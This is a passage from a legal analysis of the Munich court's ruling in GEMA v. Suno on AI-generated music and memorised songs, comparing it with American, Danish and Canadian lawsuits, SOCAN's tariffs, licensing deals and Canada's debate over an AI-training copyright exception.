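Suno also accused GEMA of provoking the result with thousands of attempts over several months. GEMA had entered 3,779 prompts, but only 338 concerned these six songs. The court pointed out that entering an identical prompt again gives the model no further guidance. Choosing the best of many tracks makes a coincidence more likely, but not by enough to explain these matches. For example, 176 prompts should produce 352 tracks. If the lyrics left two plausible choices for each note, the chance of a 30-note match somewhere among those tracks would be about one in three million.

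Suno also objected that its model is far too small to store even 1% of the training data. The court considered this irrelevant because GEMA claimed only that the model had memorised six songs. Suno itself came close to describing how a model memorises a hit when it explained that the training data can contain several versions of a song, and that distinctive lyrics or titles can then steer the model towards music with similar properties.

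Under German law, a copy can take any physical form from which people can eventually perceive the work. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards information and needs a device to play it. It did not matter that nobody could identify which numbers in the model held "Forever Young". Because Suno stored its models on servers in Germany, it had made copies there.

Suno relied on the European exception for text and data mining, which allows copying works to analyse them for patterns. The court held that this exception can cover the preparation of training data but not a copy of a song that remains in the finished model. The exception also requires lawful access, and Suno had bypassed YouTube's "rolling cipher", a system that hides a media file's address to prevent downloads.

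According to Morrison Foerster, the finding applies if the model reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts, so the ruling does not make all unlicensed training unlawful.

### Communication to the public

GEMA's main argument about the delivery of the music was that Suno made the songs available on demand, so that users could get them when and where they chose. The court found that GEMA had not proved this, because a user who may have to enter the same prompt 176 times cannot get the song at a time of their choosing. GEMA said that its other attempts had also produced infringing tracks, but it did not submit those tracks for the six songs. The court dismissed the making-available part of the claim, although CMS reports that the outputs infringed that right.

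GEMA won on its fallback argument, which relied on the broader European right of communication to the public. German law lists several examples of that right, and courts can recognise others that European law requires. The judges found that Suno had infringed this right by offering models that contained the songs and by delivering the six tracks.

For the offer of the models, it was enough that Suno gave the public a way to reach the songs, even if nobody used it. The six tracks raised a different problem because GEMA's own people had requested them. The court considered everyone who could have reached the same songs through Suno, not just those people. Anyone could register, and the service had about 2.2 million visitors in October 2024. The court regarded these potential users as a public even if only one prompt in 176 produced a copy.

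This part of the judgment looks vulnerable on appeal. The court held that users could not reliably get the songs on demand, but also that Suno was holding the songs ready for them. The court can reconcile these holdings because the broader right does not require access at a chosen time. Suno could argue that a court should not use the general right to avoid the limits of the specific one.

### Why Suno was responsible

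Suno argued that GEMA was responsible for the tracks because it had deliberately entered the lyrics of protected songs. The court held Suno directly responsible because it had chosen the training data and had designed and trained the models. The prompts contained no music, and Suno's models had determined the melody even though the user had started the process.

The court rejected a comparison with online radio recorders, for which German law can treat the user as the person who makes the copy. A recorder saves a broadcast that the user selects, whereas Suno supplied musical content that was not in the prompt. For the same reason, the court treated the generated tracks as Suno's own content, so Suno could not use the European protection for hosting companies, which covers information from users.

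The judges added that Suno would be liable even if its role had been only indirect. Researchers had shown by 2021 that neural networks can reproduce their training data, and YouTube videos taught people how to make covers with Suno. GEMA also cited a February 2025 Reddit post by a user surprised to get an error message after entering a song's original lyrics. The post suggests that Suno was filtering some lyrics by then, which could help the parties in Canada date its guardrails. GEMA said that the safeguards Suno described were not in place when the German case began in January 2025.

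Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) says the ruling makes the provider liable, not the user. That is true of these six tracks, but the court relied repeatedly on the simplicity of the prompts. It did not decide what would happen if a user uploaded a recording or wrote out a melody. It also did not rule on Suno's public music pages, because GEMA's claim concerned the generator.

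### American fair use in a German court

Before deciding whether the training was legal in the United States, the court had to explain why it could hear that claim. German law lets a collective society bring all its claims against one infringer in a single court. Lawmakers had in mind cases such as a travelling promoter who infringes in several towns. Suno objected, but the judges read the rule as also covering infringements abroad.

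They then applied American fair use, under which a court weighs four factors. In Munich, Suno argued in detail the defence it also relies on in the United States.

| Factor | Suno's argument | The Munich court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Training extracts information about music to build a tool for making new songs | The tracks have the same purpose as the originals, Suno operates commercially, and it bypassed YouTube's protection |
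| Nature of the work | The songs were already published | They are creative works, which copyright protects most strongly |
| Amount used | A model needs whole recordings to learn how a song develops | The copying reached the public in the tracks, and Suno had not shown why it needed these songs |
| Effect on the market | GEMA has not shown that anyone played the tracks instead of the originals | Free copies can replace the originals, and Suno had to prove that they do no harm |

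Suno cited two Californian rulings from 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which judges found that training language models on books was fair use. The Munich judges accepted that training a music model could also be fair use in principle. But they considered both cases different from Suno's because the authors had not shown that the models reproduced substantial parts of their books. In *Kadrey*, even prompts designed to extract the text produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks at a time.

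The court's treatment of purpose is the weakest step in its reasoning. It judged the training on these songs largely by the six tracks that GEMA obtained. Suno would say that such tracks are extremely rare and that it trained the model to make new music. An American judge might look at the whole service instead. American judges also disagree about how much it matters that a company obtained works unlawfully. The judge in *Bartz* found that Anthropic infringed by building a library of pirated books, although training on purchased books was fair use. In *Kadrey*, the judge did not treat Meta's use of a pirate library as decisive.

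The fourth factor is easier to defend on these facts. If Suno gives free users something very close to "Forever Young", some may play it instead of the original. GEMA supported this with a post by a Suno investor who said she had moved most of her listening to the platform.

### The orders and a possible appeal

The court prohibited Suno from using the six songs for training in the United States, keeping them in its models in Germany, communicating them to the German public through its service, and copying or communicating altered versions like those in the disputed tracks. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention.

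Suno must also tell GEMA how often it used four of the songs and how much it earned, and pay damages for them in an amount still to be set. GEMA did not seek money for "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", because only two of the three co-writers had signed the necessary agreement. German law allows one co-writer to stop an infringement without the others.

Suno also challenged the paperwork for the remaining songs. The court heard a witness on who had composed "Daddy Cool" and whether the late composer's representatives could sign for him, and it accepted GEMA's evidence. Resolving these challenges took considerable effort for six songs, and SOCAN has listed 137.

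JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reported that the judgment was not yet enforceable. However, GEMA can enforce the injunction before any appeal ends if it first provides security of €150,000 for each of the injunction's four parts, to protect Suno if the ruling is overturned. Enforcing the ban on training in the United States could be harder because, as the court acknowledged, a country can enforce judgments only on its own territory unless another country consents.

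The judgment was not final when the law firms wrote about it in August. Suno disagreed with it and was considering an appeal, according to Chorally's *German Suno ruling puts AI music licensing under the spotlight*, but no report has confirmed that it filed one. The judges declined Suno's request to refer questions to the European Union's Court of Justice, and no higher court is known to have reviewed their first-instance ruling on European law.

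### Koda's case in Copenhagen

The Danish society Koda sued Suno in Copenhagen in November 2025. Koda alleges that Suno trained its models on songs from Koda's repertoire without permission, and that the service generates music closely resembling some of them. Koda's examples include songs by Aqua, MØ and Christopher. No judgment had been reported by early December 2026.

Denmark and Germany are bound by the same European rules on reproduction and communication to the public. A Danish judgment could show whether another European court accepts the Munich court's reasoning, including its conclusion that a model can contain a copy of a song.

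### The American record companies

Universal and Sony are suing Suno in Massachusetts for copying their recordings to train its AI. They present similar outputs as evidence of that copying but have chosen not to sue over the outputs themselves. The case began in June 2024 and originally included Warner, which has since settled.

American law helps to explain that choice. The copyright in a recording covers only the sounds on it, so a newly made imitation does not infringe it, even if it sounds almost the same. To win a claim over an output, the companies, unlike songwriters, might have to show that it contained sounds from the original recording, which would be difficult with a model that generates new audio.

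The choice also affects fair use, because without a claim that the outputs infringe, the Massachusetts case looks more like *Bartz* and *Kadrey* than like GEMA's case. Suno can repeat its argument that training is an internal process and that listeners never hear the training copies.

The record companies can also argue that a model might harm the market by flooding it with competing works, even if none of them copies a particular original. The judge in *Kadrey* discussed this argument at length and thought it could often defeat fair use, but the authors who sued in that case had no evidence of such harm. The judge in *Bartz* did not accept that general competition from new works was enough. Suno's enormous output would give the record companies a starting point, but they would need to show an effect on their sales or licensing. The judge in *Kadrey* also suggested that a model is less transformative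 if it makes the same kind of work as those it was trained on, which would count against a music generator trained on music.

In August 2026 the court allowed the companies to pursue a separate claim over stream-ripping, the saving of a permanent copy of audio from a service that only offers it for streaming. American law forbids bypassing technology that controls access to a protected work. Suno argued in Munich that YouTube's rolling cipher controls only copying, since anyone can watch the videos. The Munich court disagreed and cited several American trial courts that had treated the cipher as an access control. The August decision does not establish that Suno broke the American rule. Suno could still lose on how it obtained the recordings even if it wins on fair use.

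The companies filed a second lawsuit on 18 September, over 60,202 more recordings. The judge had said that these belonged in a parallel case rather than an amendment to the first, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). American statutory damages run from US$750 to US$150,000 a work, with the highest amounts reserved for wilful infringement. If every recording qualified separately, damages could theoretically range from about US$45 million to US$9 billion. The top of that range exceeds Suno's US$5.4 billion valuation and is far more than SOCAN is claiming.

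The new lawsuit also covers Suno's v6 models. Campbell reports that the companies accuse Suno of indirectly training these models on unlicensed music. The allegation is unproven, but if the companies proved it, Suno could no longer answer concerns about future copying simply by saying that it had retired its older models.

No American court was known to have ruled on Suno's fair-use defence by early December. Suno first answered the original lawsuit in August 2024, but it filed a new answer on 1 September 2026, after the court allowed the stream-ripping claim, so a decision on fair use may still take some time. American judges usually consider that defence after the parties have exchanged evidence, and a jury may have to resolve disputed facts.

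### Americans who do sue over outputs

Independent musicians allege in a proposed class action that Suno's outputs infringe their copyrights, a claim the record companies avoided. The musicians' claims have survived a motion to dismiss. In deciding such a motion, an American judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they could support a valid claim. The musicians still have to prove that particular tracks copied their work.

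Chen (2026) reports in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* that groups owning music rights connected with Elvis Presley and Eminem also sued Suno in November. According to Loupia (2026), in *Suno fait l'objet de deux nouvelles plaintes pour des imitations présumées*, the Presley rights holders complain of tracks that imitate his voice, and Eminem's publisher alleges that Suno's tracks copy his lyrics. The Eminem case is closer to SOCAN's because it concerns what a songwriter wrote. Its outcome could depend heavily on whether users typed the lyrics or Suno's system produced them.

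In a separate case about names, voices and likenesses, a judge denied Suno's earlier motion to dismiss in November, after 16 more plaintiffs had joined, according to *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026).

### What could a Canadian judge use?

None of these rulings binds the Federal Court, but Canadian judges sometimes adopt foreign reasoning that fits Canada's Copyright Act. They adopted the English requirement of a causal link, but in *Rogers* they declined to follow an American decision because the two countries' laws are worded differently.

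The German court's reasoning about evidence should also apply in Canada, since it depends little on German law. If SOCAN proves that a user typed only the words of "Both Sides Now", a Canadian judge could follow the same steps: the lyrics did not determine the tune, Suno had trained on the song, and a long match was too close to be chance. SOCAN would still need its own evidence for each track. Suno did not dispute in Munich that it had trained on the six German songs, but it has not conceded this about the 137 songs in the Canadian case.

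The finding that Suno was responsible could also help SOCAN, though the legal questions in Canada are different. The Munich judges asked who had determined the content of the track. In Canada, the first issue is who communicated the song to the public and, if that was the user, whether Suno authorized it. Suno's control over the melody is relevant to both and also supports SOCAN's answer to the hosting defence. The German reasoning would help SOCAN much less with a track that a user made by uploading a recording.

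The Munich judgment could help both sides on the performing right. The court counted everyone who could access a song through Suno as the public, although GEMA's own people had generated the tracks in evidence. SOCAN could use that to argue that a Canadian court should consider Suno's private users together. That would go further than *Rogers*, which involved services that repeatedly sent out songs from a catalogue, whereas the Munich court accepted potential access to songs that might appear only once in 176 attempts.

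Suno, in turn, could cite the failure of GEMA's claim about on-demand access, because Canada's section 2.4(1.1) uses almost the same language about a place and time that a person individually chooses. If a song appears only after many attempts, a Canadian judge could reasonably decide that offering the model does not make the song available. SOCAN could not simply rely on the broader European right under which GEMA's claim succeeded. Canada's general right of communication concerns transmissions to the public under *Rogers*, and an unused model has transmitted nothing.

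This affects SOCAN's broad allegation that Suno infringes by offering its platform to Canadians, but not SOCAN's claim over the 150 public tracks. SOCAN's facts on those tracks are stronger than GEMA's were, because listeners could play them without entering a prompt.

Other parts of the German ruling depend on rights or rules that are absent from SOCAN's case. The finding that a model contains copies concerns the reproduction right, which SOCAN has not asserted. That finding could matter if publishers or CMRRA later sued and could show that Suno kept its models on servers in Canada. The outside company that hosted the models in Germany operates servers around the world, but the judgment does not establish whether Suno used any in Canada. The text-and-data-mining exception comes from European law, and the court's power to rule on training in the United States came from a German statute about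 collective societies.

A fair-use ruling in Massachusetts would carry even less weight on the performing right. Canada has no fair-use exception, and the record companies' case is about copying recordings to train a model. A win there would not entitle Suno to stream a copy of "Life is a Highway" in Toronto. Even if Suno lost, SOCAN would still have to prove that each track copied a song and that Suno communicated it to the public. Evidence from the American case could be more useful than the ruling, especially if it showed which recordings Suno used and when its filters began to operate.

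The decision to let the independent musicians' claims proceed offers a Canadian judge little guidance because no court has compared their songs with Suno's tracks on full evidence. A final judgment in that case or the Eminem case could help more, particularly on whether Suno or its users are responsible for what a track contains.

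## How could Suno be licensed in Canada, and will the law change?

Suno could get permission to stream SOCAN's songs in Canada by negotiating a licence or by paying under a tariff. If talks fail, either side can ask the Copyright Board to set a rate for Suno alone.

### Agreements, tariffs and individual rates

Online music services normally get their licences through private agreements. The Government of Canada's *Budget Implementation Act, 2018, No. 2* (2018) lets a collective society like SOCAN either make an agreement or file a proposed tariff. SOCAN (2023) announced that it would drop audio-only services from its proposed tariff for 2014 to 2018, calling a tariff for them "not necessary" because it already had arrangements with the known users. The Copyright Board of Canada's *Online Music Video Services (2014-2018)* (2025) reports that SOCAN also collected all its royalties for online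 music videos in those years under agreements.

An agreement overrides any tariff on the matters it covers. It could settle claims over past streams, require particular filters and keep the price secret. Either side may file the agreement with the Board. Filing exempts its royalties from the Competition Act's ban on conspiracies between competitors, but also lets the Commissioner of Competition read the agreement and ask the Board to review it.

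A tariff takes longer. SOCAN has to file its proposal more than 14 months before the tariff takes effect, and users have 30 days after publication to object. The Board can change the rates before approving them. It has to consider the public interest and what a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree to in a competitive market. Unless SOCAN filed a tariff for AI music generators by October 2026, one can't start before 2029.

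An individual rate may suit Suno better. The current Copyright Act allows a user or a society to apply to the Board for one when they cannot agree. Until the Board decides, the user may keep using the works if it has offered to pay the applicable royalties. Suno could gain temporary protection for new streams this way, though it is unclear what it would have to offer when no rate exists yet. The Board may also refuse the application, and SOCAN's lawsuit could still cover earlier streams.

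### Do the online music tariffs fit Suno?

SOCAN's Tariff 22.A covers online music services. The table shows how its rates for on-demand audio have changed.

| Years | Status | SOCAN's rate | Rule on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | Approved | 5.3% of revenue, or 3.48% if listeners can also save tracks for offline play | None |
| 2024–2026 | Proposed in 2022 | 10.3% of revenue, multiplied by the share of plays that need a SOCAN licence | None |
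| 2027–2029 | Proposed in 2025 | The same | Excludes AI training and output |

The 10.3% is what SOCAN asked for, and the Board has approved much lower rates before.

Under the proposal that SOCAN (2022) filed for 2024 to 2026, a service owes

royalty = 10.3% × revenue × (plays that need a SOCAN licence ÷ all plays).

An ordinary streaming service pays 8.24% of its revenue if four-fifths of its plays need a licence. Suppose, hypothetically, that Suno earned C$10 million a year in Canada and that one play in 100,000 was of a track that copied a SOCAN song. On the same basis, Suno would owe about C$10 a year. The highest statutory award available to a collective society is ten times the amount owed, which would be only about C$103.

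So a tariff of this kind would cost Suno little and might protect it from infringement suits. The Act bars such a suit against anyone who has paid or offered to pay the royalties in an approved tariff. If no tariff has been approved, an offer to pay the royalties in a proposed one is enough, as long as that tariff will apply to the act in question. The 2022 proposal defines an online music service as one that delivers streams of music, as Suno's public pages do. Suno could offer the C$10 and argue that SOCAN can no longer sue over later streams. SOCAN would answer that the tariff licenses known songs on services that report what they play. Suno is not known to have made such an offer.

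Withdrawing the proposal might not help SOCAN. If the Board approves a withdrawal, the Copyright Act bars suits over acts the tariff would have covered, up to the first anniversary of SOCAN's application.

The tariff that SOCAN (2025) proposed for 2027 to 2029 expressly does not authorize the use of SOCAN's songs to train an AI system or to generate output with one. SOCAN put the same exclusion in its proposed tariff for online audiovisual services. If the Board approves the wording, from January 2027 Suno could not rely on an offer to pay under Tariff 22.A. SOCAN would also give up the chance to claim a multiple of the unpaid royalties under that tariff.

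The new proposal also excludes tracks generated solely by AI from the total number of plays. Suppose a streaming service has 100 plays, 80 of SOCAN songs and 20 of these AI tracks. It would pay 8.24% of its revenue under the old formula and the full 10.3% under the new one, so the AI tracks would no longer dilute the songwriters' share. The change makes sense for a service that carries some AI music, but on Suno, where AI generates nearly everything, the total could be close to zero and the formula would stop working.

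The reporting rules also fit Suno poorly. For each file it streams, a service has to report every work's title and authors. If it claims that a file needs no licence, it has to show why. Spotify can get most of that information from whoever supplies the recording. Suno may not know that a track follows an existing song until someone compares the two.

### Can SOCAN force a tariff on Suno?

In the Supreme Court of Canada case *York University v. Access Copyright* (2021), a collective society tried to make an unwilling user pay. York had held a licence to photocopy works in Access Copyright's repertoire since 1994. The licence cost C$3.38 per full-time student a year, plus 10 cents for each page in a course pack, according to the Court's plain-language summary. When renewal talks went badly, Access Copyright obtained an interim tariff from the Copyright Board. York paid it from January to July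 2011, then stopped.

The judges ruled unanimously for York on the tariff, holding that an approved tariff limits what a society can charge but does not oblige anyone to take the licence. Nobody can be a licensee and an infringer at once. A user who accepts the licence but doesn't pay owes a debt, while one who refuses it and uses the works anyway may be an infringer.

The Court based this partly on history. Parliament first regulated collective societies to protect users from the market power of the early performing rights societies, which had gained control of most popular music. Letting a society impose a licence would defeat that purpose.

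SOCAN therefore probably cannot bill Suno under a tariff that Suno has never accepted. The judges were interpreting an older version of the Act, but the current section on collecting royalties uses very similar wording.

York's victory would not help Suno much. Access Copyright could not sue for infringement because it held only non-exclusive licences from authors and publishers, but SOCAN owns the performing right by assignment, so it can sue a company that refuses its licence, as it has done. Suno can decline the tariff, but it then needs a defence or a way to keep SOCAN's songs off its Canadian service.

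### What Warner and BMG could license

Suno made its first deal with a major record company in November 2025, when Warner settled its part of the American lawsuit. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno* reports that Warner's artists and songwriters can choose whether Suno uses their names, voices and compositions in new AI-generated music. BMG followed on 12 August 2026 with an agreement that covers recordings and publishing, applies to artists and songwriters who opt in, and settles Suno's past use of BMG's catalogue, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG*. MusicRadar's *AI's ties to major labels deepen as Suno strikes licensing deal* adds that the payments cover both past and future training.

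Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said in Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) that the company shares revenue with its partners but has not disclosed the terms.

Neither company mentioned the Canadian performing right in its announcement. Even a publisher such as BMG normally cannot license that right, because songwriters have assigned it to SOCAN or to a foreign society that SOCAN represents.

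A songwriter's consent may not be enough to let fans remix their songs on Suno. Axios reports that the singer-songwriter Ali Gatie lets fans use Suno to remix his songs with new lyrics and production. If a SOCAN member made the same offer, Suno would normally still need SOCAN's licence to stream the remixes to the Canadian public. The member may therefore need SOCAN and Suno to reach a deal.

Brody told Axios that Suno trained v6 on licensed Warner music and its own user data, and drew on technical lessons and user preferences from its earlier models. He did not say whether the user data includes audio. If it does, that audio might include uploads of existing songs, or old Suno outputs that copied them, and v6 could learn melodies from those. A licence for Warner's catalogue would not cover a melody from a song that somebody else owned.

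### How much should a licence cost?

The price depends mainly on what Suno is paying for. If SOCAN licensed only the copies that get past Suno's filters, the price could be as low as the C$10 in the earlier example. But SOCAN is likely to want payment for what its whole repertoire contributes to the service. At a rate of 10.3% of all Canadian revenue, songwriters would receive C$1.03 million a year from the same hypothetical C$10 million in revenue.

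GEMA asked for more in 2024, proposing that companies offering generative AI music pay 30% of their net income from it, or C$3 million on C$10 million. This is GEMA's asking price and covers more uses than the performing right, so SOCAN could not simply copy it. Suno would also have to pay record companies and the owners of reproduction rights out of the same revenue.

A revenue share is easy to calculate, but it does not determine which songwriters get the money. Streaming services pay according to what people play. On Suno, people mostly play new tracks whose relation to any particular existing song is unknown.

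A training fee avoids that problem by paying for the songs that go into the model. The Swedish society STIM offers such a licence. According to *Sweden’s STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music*, it allows a company to copy recordings and compositions to train one version of a model, and each later version needs a new licence. The company can distribute the resulting music through subscription services but needs separate licences for television, radio, advertising and films. Songwriters would earn money even if the model never reproduced their work, but a flat fee could pay the same for a song that influenced thousands of outputs as for one that influenced none.

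STIM's licence is meant to address this through attribution, which means estimating, as a percentage, how much each training song influenced an output. The technology comes from the company Sureel, and developers have to build it into the model during training. Suno could not easily add such a system to models it has already trained.

Attribution would also split the money into very small payments. Suno's revenue is roughly 16 cents per output. If songwriters received 10.3% of that and the system credited one song with 1% of the influence, the song would earn about 0.016 cents per output, or one dollar for around 6,000 such outputs.

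The percentages could also be disputed. Two songs may share a chord progression that neither writer owns, and different methods could divide the credit differently. A melody a user uploads may be unrelated to the training data, so the system would have to check uploads separately. Attribution also goes beyond what copyright requires, since a song can influence a track without the track copying a substantial part of it. Suno might agree to pay for influence as part of a deal, but SOCAN could not get a court to order payment for influence alone.

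### Musical AI and CMRRA

SOCAN is already preparing for this kind of licence. Hathout reports that about a month before it sued, SOCAN announced a collaboration with Musical AI, a Canadian company that offers attribution and consent-management tools. SOCAN's announcement says Musical AI assesses how much a track draws on recordings separately from how much it draws on compositions. SOCAN needs that distinction because it collects only for compositions. SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators* presents attribution to members as one possible answer to AI companies' failure to disclose how they use music.

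SOCAN also wants all AI use to be opt-in, which is hard to combine with its usual all-inclusive licences. If a tenth of its members refused to join a Suno licence, Suno would have to identify their songs and keep them out of its public tracks. Suno would still have much of the filtering problem it has now.

Buying CMRRA would let SOCAN offer a deal that also covers copies on Canadian servers, at least for the publishers CMRRA represents. Music Business Worldwide's *SOCAN acquires CMRRA from SoundExchange* reports that the parties kept the price confidential.

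It might also make a lawsuit over training easier to bring, but owning CMRRA does not mean owning the rights it administers. After *York University*, a society with only non-exclusive licences cannot sue for infringement by itself. CMRRA's power to sue would depend on its contracts with publishers, who might have to bring the case themselves or join it. Whoever sued would also have to show that copying took place in Canada.

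### Should Canada allow AI training without permission?

In February 2026, SOCAN launched its "no exceptions" campaign, which asked the federal government to rule out any new copyright exception that would let companies train AI on protected works without permission or payment. The campaign lasted five weeks and gathered almost 9,000 signatures, according to SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN completes five week no exceptions campaign for AI licensing*. SOCAN's chief executive, Jennifer Brown, had met Prime Minister Mark Carney in late 2025, along with Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, president of CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies.

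SOCAN supports its position by pointing to Australia, which has ruled out an exception, and Britain, where the government decided not to go ahead with its proposal for one.

Supporters of an exception usually argue first that a model learns patterns, which copyright does not protect, and that the copies made during training never reach an audience. Suno makes a similar argument in its American defence. Supporters also argue that no developer can negotiate with the owners of millions of works, so a licensing requirement would favour the richest companies and shut out universities and start-ups. They add that if Canada is stricter than other countries, developers can train their models abroad and still sell the service to Canadians.

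SOCAN replies that licensing musical works to AI companies is "achievable and practical". The deals with Warner and BMG support that claim, at least for a company as rich as Suno. Collective licensing can also spare a developer from negotiating with each writer, and a fee based on revenue would cost a small company little. The point about training abroad is harder to answer, because it is unclear whether a Canadian ban would apply to a model trained in the United States.

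The government has consulted on adding an AI-training exception to the Copyright Act, but Parliament had not added one by 19 October 2026. At the government's summit on AI and culture in Banff in March 2026, SOCAN was still pressing it to reject an exception. At the House of Commons heritage committee, a witness named Ducharme complained that Ottawa had invested C$2.4 billion in AI and none of it directly in culture, according to openparliament.ca. Ruling out an exception would leave the courts to decide whether training is legal under existing law, including fair dealing.

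An exception for training would probably leave SOCAN's present claim intact, because it would excuse copying songs to build a model, while SOCAN is suing over what Suno streams afterwards. The Munich court made a similar distinction when it held that the European exception for text and data mining did not cover songs that remained in the finished model. Parliament could write an exception broad enough to protect some outputs, but that would go well beyond the usual argument for letting companies analyse music. A new exception would also not normally excuse streams from before it became law.

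A Canadian copyright exception for AI training could still weaken SOCAN in negotiations. Suno would no longer need to pay for any training it did in Canada, so SOCAN and CMRRA would have fewer rights to license to it. SOCAN's main leverage would be its claim over Suno's outputs, especially if it won a broad injunction.

The courts may rule on training before Parliament legislates on it. Three Canadian writers filed a proposed class action against Google in the Federal Court earlier in 2026, alleging that it used copyrighted works without a licence to develop its AI tools, Hathout reports. That case concerns copying for training, which SOCAN left out of its claim against Suno. A ruling for the writers would help songwriters and publishers who want to sue over training, but it would not decide when streaming an AI-generated song infringes the performing right.
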